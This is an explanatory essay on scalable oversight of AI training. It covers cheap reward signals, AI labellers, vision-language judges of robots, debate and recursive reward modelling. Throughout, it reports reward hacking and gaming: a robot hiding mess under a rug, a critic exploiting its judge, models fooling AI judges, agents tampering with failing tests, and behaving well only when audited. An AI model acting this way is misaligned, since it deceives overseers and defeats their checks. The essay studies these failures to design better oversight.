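A cleaning robot can practise in simulation, but somebody still has to judge whether the real office is clean. The owner might inspect it thoroughly only once a month. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the robot could learn a chain of substitutes that take less of the owner's time. Asking the owner whether the office is clean takes seconds and usually predicts the result of the inspection. Checking for visible dirt takes no human time but is less accurate.

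### Checking the cheap signals

Each substitute works only under certain conditions, and the robot has to learn which. Suppose the check for visible dirt has matched 19 of 20 inspections in rooms with bare floors, but only 11 of 20 in rooms with rugs. The robot can rely on the check where floors are bare and ask the owner about rooms with rugs.

The occasional inspections also give the robot less reason to cheat. If its reward comes from the inspections, and it uses visible dirt only to predict their results, pushing the mess under a rug makes its predictions worse without earning it more reward. Amodei and colleagues thought such a robot might have a reason to show people what it had done, because it would then get more useful feedback.

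To deter the robot from hiding the mess, the inspections have to be frequent enough, or the penalty for failing one large enough. Suppose hiding the mess earns the robot 1 extra point every evening, and the owner inspects a random 5% of evenings. The robot still gains on average by hiding the mess unless it loses more than 20 points for a failed inspection. The robot must also be unable to predict when the owner will inspect, and the inspection has to include looking under the rug, where the mess is hidden.

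### Letting an AI model label the easy cases

An AI model can be another inexpensive source of feedback, labelling most of the behaviour while people label the cases that are hard for the model. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, ROVED, for simulated robot arms. A small vision-language model turns each picture into one list of numbers and a sentence such as "open the door" into another, and the similarity between them serves as a rough reward. ROVED then compares two clips and labels the one with the higher total reward "preferred".

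ROVED then checks this label against the reward model it is training. If the label is reasonably likely under the reward model, ROVED keeps it. If the label's probability is below one in 1,000, ROVED reverses it. ROVED treats pairs in between as uncertain and sends some of them to an oracle, which can be a person or a much larger AI model. The oracle's answers are used to train both the reward model and the small vision-language model.

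On eight tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE's performance while using 50% to 80% fewer answers from the oracle. With a vision-language model already adapted to a related task, ROVED used 2,500 answers to match PEBBLE's performance with 25,000. The small model achieved no meaningful success by itself, so the oracle's answers were essential. Ghosh and colleagues report no tests with human participants.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to label training data for language models. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses, and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. It keeps the labels at the top, reverses those at the very bottom, and has people label pairs near the bottom. Each human label counts four times in the next round of training.

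With human labels for 6% of one dataset, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With 7% of another, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. Human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. In a separate test, accuracy rose to about 88% after five rounds with human labels but stayed at about 76% without them.

However, Xu and colleagues reused human labels from two old datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they first reversed 20% to 25% of the labels to match a reward model's predictions. This probably corrected many human mistakes, but it may also have made the answers counted as correct easier for another reward model to learn. The savings in human work might be smaller with new labels.

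*RLTHF* and ROVED can also both miss mistakes that the AI labeller makes consistently. The reward model learns the mistake, so its preferences match the labeller's and no person reviews the pair. As a precaution, *RLTHF* has people check a sample of the labels it trusts most, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. For a dataset of 161,000 pairs, that is at most about 160 checks. These would almost certainly catch an error if one in 20 trusted labels were wrong, but would probably catch none if only one in 500 were.

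### Vision-language models as judges of real robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score videos of a robot's attempts from 1 to 5, in place of human raters. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

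On 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores, the larger of their two models had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models tested. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 points. The team then used both models to train a real robot arm and compared them with a person who marked each attempt.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
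|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance, but the difference between the person and Gemini is too large to be. Automated marking saved little human work. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or 86 episodes of the maximum length, and marking that many videos takes minutes. Resetting the scene for each attempt probably takes longer.

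Other recordings have proved much harder to judge. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and RoboReward 8B scored 0.62. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully in its socket, no model scored above 0.60. The models tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, and longer reasoning didn't eliminate this tendency.

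An error rate of 23% does the most harm early in training, when most attempts fail. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of its first 100 attempts, and the judge labels 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures correctly. The judge will mark about 15 of the 20 successes as successes, but also about 18 of the 80 failures. More than half of the rewarded attempts will be failures.

*TOPReward* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 0.965 on 279 recordings. This is the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, so it isn't directly comparable with balanced accuracy. The recordings also came from a single benchmark. An owner who wants to use such a model should first test it on recordings of their own robot.

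### Showing a person both sides

People can also keep the final decision and use AI models to inform it. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. If the cleaning robot reports that the office is clean, an opponent with access to the same recordings could point out the lump in the rug.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind of AI assistance with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers designed the study so that about half of the people would start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

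Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't improve it. Groups of judges who used weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Still, the 57.6% from debate is only a little better than tossing a coin. Even if the remaining mistakes were random, a reward model would need about 43 times as many answers at that accuracy as perfectly accurate ones to detect a small difference.

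People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated particular people reached 78.5%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, however, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been due to chance.

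*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people checking AI answers. It points to a difficulty for any such assistance, which is that the judges have already seen the answer of a system they know is usually right.

Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because the agent gets thousands of verdicts and can learn what influences them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

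Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic provided about 45% of the gain that correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because without correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked.

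The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its criticisms grew much longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. The team fixed this with a 150-word limit, but the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a complicated mistake. The judge was an AI model throughout, so the experiment needed no human labels, but the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a critic trained to persuade them.

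### Training helpers to judge the next agent

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, describes recursive reward modelling, in which each agent helps people judge a more capable one. People first train an agent on a narrow task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge another agent on a harder task, and they repeat the process with harder and harder tasks.

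For example, judging a novel takes many hours of reading. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and people could train each helper by judging these shorter pieces of work. For the cleaning robot, one helper might compare photographs taken before and after cleaning, and another might list everything the robot had moved. The owner could then check a short report and a few doubtful places in minutes.

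The approach assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. It also requires the helpers to check everything that matters. If none of them checks for fumes, the robot may learn to use a cleaning fluid that makes the floor shine but the air unpleasant to breathe. The 2018 paper suggests having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for anything the first left out.

Researchers do not yet know whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. If each of four stages preserved 95% of what people cared about and nothing corrected the losses, about 81% (0.95⁴) would remain. Agents might reduce the losses by looking for one another's mistakes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people need tools to detect deceptive behaviour in both the reward model and the agent.

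There is much less evidence for recursive reward modelling than for AI labels or debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes related research from 2025 on four games in which one system oversees another. For a given difference in strength between the two systems, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. The games don't measure how many human labels a chain of helpers would save or how accurate its final judgements would be.

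### When training exploits the judge's mistakes

Training favours whatever scores highest, so if the reward is sometimes wrong, training will also favour behaviour that scores highly by mistake. Suppose the errors in the reward follow a bell curve as wide as that of the behaviour's true quality. Behaviour that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points will be error. Searching harder finds higher scores, but also larger errors. If the reward model greatly overrates some harmful trick, the agent may end up worse than when it started.

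*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* shows an example from an Atari game. Researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

The same thing happens with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps.

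| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62%, rising to 100% | 33%, falling to 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57%, rising to 91% | 33%, falling to 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47%, rising to 58% | 33%, unchanged |

This small model didn't clearly improve even when it trained on the correct answers, so the judges weren't the only obstacle. But a model three times as large improved by 5 percentage points with the correct answers and didn't clearly improve with any of the judges.

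Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers, but the largest Qwen judge still accepted about half of them by the end. In one solution, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. The judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting judgements of the agent's current behaviour, as Ye and Benton did, because any trick the agent repeats will soon appear among the examples. But between rounds of questions, the agent can still exploit a gap, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker. More questions also won't help if the trick fools people.

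Another remedy is to reduce the reward when the reward model is uncertain. Suppose three reward models give a clip scores of 9, 5 and 1. Their average is 5, but subtracting the standard deviation of 3.3 leaves 1.7. A clip that all three models score as 4 keeps its 4, so the agent will prefer it. *VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler rule with a vision-language judge that reported success too readily. It counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of failures marked as successes.

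This test doesn't catch confident mistakes. The wrong sum in Wang's study scored 0.82, although that judge used a different scale. Reward models trained on the same wrong labels may also agree with one another, and combining different models doesn't necessarily help much. When Navasardyan and colleagues took a vote among their three best judges of robot videos, balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. A penalty for uncertainty also discourages exploration, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimism does.

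### When people are mistaken about what happened

In 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding the ball, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. Asking people more often wouldn't have solved this, because they were correctly judging what they thought they saw.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to explain how an agent could learn from mistaken judges. They describe behaviour as a set of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and compare two sums:

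true value = Σ λ(ω) × R(ω)

judge's score = Σ ε(ω) × R(ω)

Here λ(ω) is how much of feature ω the behaviour really contains, ε(ω) is how much of it the judge believes is there, and R(ω) is how much the judge values it.

Suppose a judge gives the hand in front of the ball a score of 1, believing that the hand is holding the ball. An ordinary reward model would assign a value of 1 to putting the hand there. A system that takes the judge's belief into account can assign that value to holding the ball instead. The behaviour's true value was 0, because the hand wasn't holding the ball, but the system has still learned the right goal from the judge's mistaken score.

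This doesn't work for features that the judge never believes are present. If the cleaning robot's owner never suspects there is dirt under the rug, ε for hidden dirt is always 0, and the owner's scores can't be used to work out how much they would mind it. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs, taken over everything the judge can observe, cover every possible combination of features. In this example, the owner could fill the gap by lifting the rug once and scoring what was there.

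In practice, nobody knows exactly which features a person uses or what they believe in every case. Lang and Forré showed that a broader model of beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can, and they suggest building it from a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this proposal.

Giving the judge a better view is simpler. A second camera could have shown the space between the hand and the ball. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues had a model find the part of the picture that would show whether the robot had succeeded, then judge only that part. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 judgements but introduced 160 new mistakes.

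On the hardest assembly tasks, cropping raised balanced accuracy only from 0.57 to 0.59. The models received only images, although some of the original recordings included sound or force measurements that might have shown whether two parts were touching. Even with more cameras and sensors, training can still favour an agent that hides the mess where none of them can detect it.

### Right results by the wrong method

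An agent can also produce the right result in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies this in language models' solutions to hard science problems. For example, a model may skip the analysis a problem was meant to test and instead find the number by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range where the answer could lie. On a sample of 300 solutions, AI auditors from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26% as shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, partly because it applied the rules too broadly. The auditors also missed shortcuts on problems too hard for them.

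Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, mention other ways AI systems have gamed their tasks, including leaving work incomplete and tampering with failing tests. A check of the final result can easily miss such behaviour. For example, a judge who sees only an empty desk can't tell whether the cleaning robot filed the papers or threw them away.

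Random audits can catch this if the auditor examines how the robot reached the result. They also include cases that every model is confident about, which queries selected by uncertainty tend to leave out. But they often miss rare cheating. If the robot throws papers away on one evening in ten, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one such evening. If it does so on one evening in 100, the chance is 18%.

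An audit also comes too late to prevent irreversible damage. If the robot can tell when an audit is coming, it may learn to file the papers only on evenings when it will be audited.

### Use by AI companies

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Laboratories may be using methods they haven't described publicly. Anthropic's auto mode already uses AI models to block a coding agent's actions, but this is different from training an agent through debate or recursive reward modelling.

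Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Debate is designed for difficult judgements, and in the study by Carro and colleagues, a debate could run to 600 words, or about two and a half minutes of reading. The 96 robots that learned to pack phones finished about 24 attempts a minute, so judging every attempt with a debate of that length would keep about 60 people reading continuously.
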